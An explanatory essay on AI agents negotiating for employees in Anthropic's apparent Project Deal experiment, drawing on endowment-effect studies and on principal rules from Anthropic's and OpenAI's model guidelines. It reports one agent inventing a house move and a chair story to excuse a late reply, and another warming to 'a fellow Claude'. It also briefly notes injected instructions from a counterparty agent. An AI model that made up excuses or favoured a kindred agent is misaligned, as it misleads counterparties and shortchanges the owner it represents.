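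The most dramatic plea of need came from the agent of an employee called Rowan, who had asked it to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. The agent wrote that its boots had holes in them and that a bike would turn everything around. It also revealed that it had up to 100 dollars to spend, which a careful buyer would not have disclosed. The seller's agent reduced its price from 75 dollars to 65. If sellers' agents gave large discounts for hardship, many more buyers would have their agents feign it. An agent designed to take need into account would therefore require evidence beyond the buyer's word.

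The completed deals are also poor evidence of what the owners valued. A purchase usually suggests that the buyer thought the thing was worth its price, but here the agent made that judgement. Training the next agent on these deals would teach it Claude's guesses about people. For example, the duplicate snowboard would count as evidence that its owner wanted two.

### Why sellers ask for more than buyers pay

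Even when people answer for themselves, their price for an object can depend on whether they own it. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave mugs to a random half of a class of 44 Cornell University students and let the other half buy them. Because the assignment was random, the two halves should have valued the mugs about equally, and about 11 mugs should have changed hands in each round, but only one to four did. Sellers typically wanted at least $5.25, while buyers would pay $2.25 to $2.75.

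To check whether confusion about the rules or the effort of trading had put students off, Kahneman and colleagues first had the same students trade tokens using the same kind of form. Each student could exchange a token for a fixed sum of cash, which differed from person to person. The students made 33 trades over three rounds, exactly as many as the theory predicted, so neither explanation seems to account for why so few mugs changed hands.

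Another possible explanation was that people were haggling out of habit, since sellers in everyday life often gain by exaggerating what a thing is worth to them. Kahneman and colleagues therefore ran a version in which they drew the price at random after people had written down their limits. Exaggerating could then only hurt the seller. If she would accept 5 dollars but wrote 6, and the price turned out to be 5.50, she would miss a sale she wanted. Sellers still asked for 5.75 dollars and buyers offered 2.25.

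Two further experiments added a group of "choosers", who had no mug and could take either a mug or a sum of money. The typical (median) values were:

| Group | What they decided | 77 students | 117 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | Keep the mug they had just received, or sell it | $7.12 | $7.00 |
| Choosers | Take a mug, or take money | $3.12 | $3.50 |
| Buyers | Spend their own money on a mug, or keep the money | $2.87 | $2.00 |

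Sellers and choosers had the same options, to go home with either a mug or some money, so differences in wealth can't explain why sellers valued the mug at about twice as much. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people give more weight to losing a thing than to gaining it, and call the resulting rise in its value the endowment effect. Sentimental value can't explain the gap either, because sellers had owned their mugs for only a few minutes. Ana's attachment to her father's coat would add to this effect.

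Other economists dispute the cause of the gap. Plott and Zeiler (2011), in *The Willingness to Pay*, say that in their 2005 experiments the gap for goods such as mugs appeared or disappeared depending on whether the procedure guarded against misunderstandings about how the researchers were measuring value. On this view, many sellers who ask for 7 dollars have misunderstood the question.

A reassessment of that work, *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*, confirmed that the gap for mugs disappeared under Plott and Zeiler's procedure but found that a gap for lottery tickets persisted, so clearing up misunderstandings may not always be enough. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) then failed to replicate Plott and Zeiler's findings in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*. The gap is well documented, but its size depends on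 the procedure, and neither explanation seems to cover all the results.

An agent that sells things for people needs to know why an owner asks a higher price. It should respect that price if the owner would really feel the loss, but explain the question and ask again if the owner has misunderstood it. In a short chat about many belongings, the agent has little time to find out which is the case.

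The gap may have been smaller in Project Deal than in the mug experiments. Kahneman and colleagues expect no endowment effect when people hold goods only to resell them, and someone clearing out a closet is in a similar position. Anthropic could test this by asking some sellers what they would pay for the same item if a colleague owned it.

### What an agent would learn from each question

The answers to different questions are not interchangeable, even when they all come as dollar amounts:

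| Question to the owner | What an agent would learn | How it could mislead the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How much do you want for it? | An asking price | The owner might accept much less |
| What is the least you would accept? | A selling valuation | Dislike of loss, attachment and haggling can all raise the answer |
| Would you rather receive one of these or 5 dollars? | What gaining one is worth | Giving up one's own may feel different |
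| What is the most you would pay for one? | A buying valuation | A poorer person may want it just as much but offer less |
| Would you swap yours for an exact copy? | Whether the owner is attached to this one | A refusal doesn't show how strong the attachment is |
| Do you have another, and what would happen without it? | Facts about need | A buyer who wants a discount may exaggerate |

Project Deal recorded asking prices, minimum prices and what people would pay. This was enough for the agents to bargain over unwanted goods, but not to recognise someone's attachment or need.

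An agent that confuses two of these questions can leave its owner worse off. Suppose it learns from her past purchases that she would pay 2.87 dollars for a mug. It sells hers for 4 dollars and records a gain of 1.13. But if she is like the typical seller in the smaller experiment, she wouldn't have sold it for less than 7.12 dollars, so by her own valuation she has lost 3.12. A personal reward model has the same problem if its training data don't show whether she was buying, selling or choosing.

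Minimum prices can mislead an agent too. An owner may set a minimum of 30 dollars to make the agent hold out, although she would accept 20 if nobody offered more. The agent would then turn down a buyer who offered 25 dollars, and both people would lose a deal they wanted. To discourage this, the agent could explain that it will treat the minimum as a firm limit, not an opening offer. It could also ask her about any offer just below the limit.

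### The person on the other side

An agent that understood its owner perfectly would still need a rule for how to treat the other person. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, distinguishes between people whose instructions Claude should follow, called principals, and people whose interests it should consider. The principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users of those products. When Claude negotiates for one person against another person's agent, neither that agent nor its owner is a principal. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party but should not represent their interests.

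Suppose Ana's agent is selling one of her spare winter coats for 60 dollars, though she would accept 30. Dan's agent offers 35 and explains that he has no coat. Under Anthropic's rule, Ana's agent couldn't invent a rival buyer who has offered 55. It also shouldn't cut the price to 30 for Dan's sake, because the money is Ana's. But it could tell her about Dan and ask what she wants. She might sell him the coat for 30 dollars or give it to him.

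It seems best for Ana to decide how generous to be and for the agent to make sure she has the facts. But the agent must be able to reach her, which Project Deal did not allow. Owners there could be generous only by saying so in advance, as Mark did. Anthropic says agents should not work this way in the real world. Its constitution tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. A quick message to the owner before buying the snowboard would have prevented that mistake too.

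While arranging the dog outing, one agent also fell short of the standard of honesty. It apologised for a late reply, blamed a move to a new home and told a story about a chair. Anthropic describes these details as made up and suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human on the internet. This lie was harmless, but an agent that invents a house move might also invent a service history for a bike with bad brakes. Anthropic announced the constitution in January 2026, after the market had closed, so Project Deal did not test the published text.

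Claude should follow the same rule when the other agent is also Claude. In the real market, an employee named Mikaela told her agent to buy itself a present for under 5 dollars. It offered 3 dollars for 19 ping-pong balls, and the seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude". Nobody lost much, but a seller should not get a worse price because her agent feels or imitates kinship with the buyer's agent.

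An agent may also have more than one principal on its own side. A company that ran a marketplace with Claude would be the operator, and the constitution generally gives operators more trust than users. If the company earned a commission on every sale, it might prefer a quick deal to a good one. The constitution says that operators cannot override some of the things users are entitled to, but Ana would still want to know who else was giving her agent instructions.

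OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also assigns each instruction a level of authority, and the model should give priority to the higher level when two conflict. Users and developers can change many defaults, but not the hard rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists being misled by a third party as a risk, for example through malicious instructions hidden in a website, and tells the assistant to follow the chain of command. By the same reasoning, if Dan's agent ordered Ana's agent to accept 10 dollars, her agent should treat the order as information about what Dan's side wants. Anthropic's constitution likewise says to treat instructions in documents and search results as information.

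A chain of command can determine whom an agent obeys, but not how much it should care about everyone else. Anthropic wants the agent to consider the other person without taking their side. Lawyers work similarly, and this is reasonable when both people have good representation. It is less reassuring when one agent is much better than the other, because an Opus agent could be completely honest with a Haiku agent and still get a higher price from the Haiku agent's owner.

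A marketplace could reduce this problem by giving everyone the same model, as Anthropic did in two of its four markets. It could also show owners what similar items had sold for, so they could see when their agent had done badly. Neither measure would help Dan if he had only 20 dollars and nobody would sell him a coat for less than 30; he would need Ana's generosity or help from outside the market.
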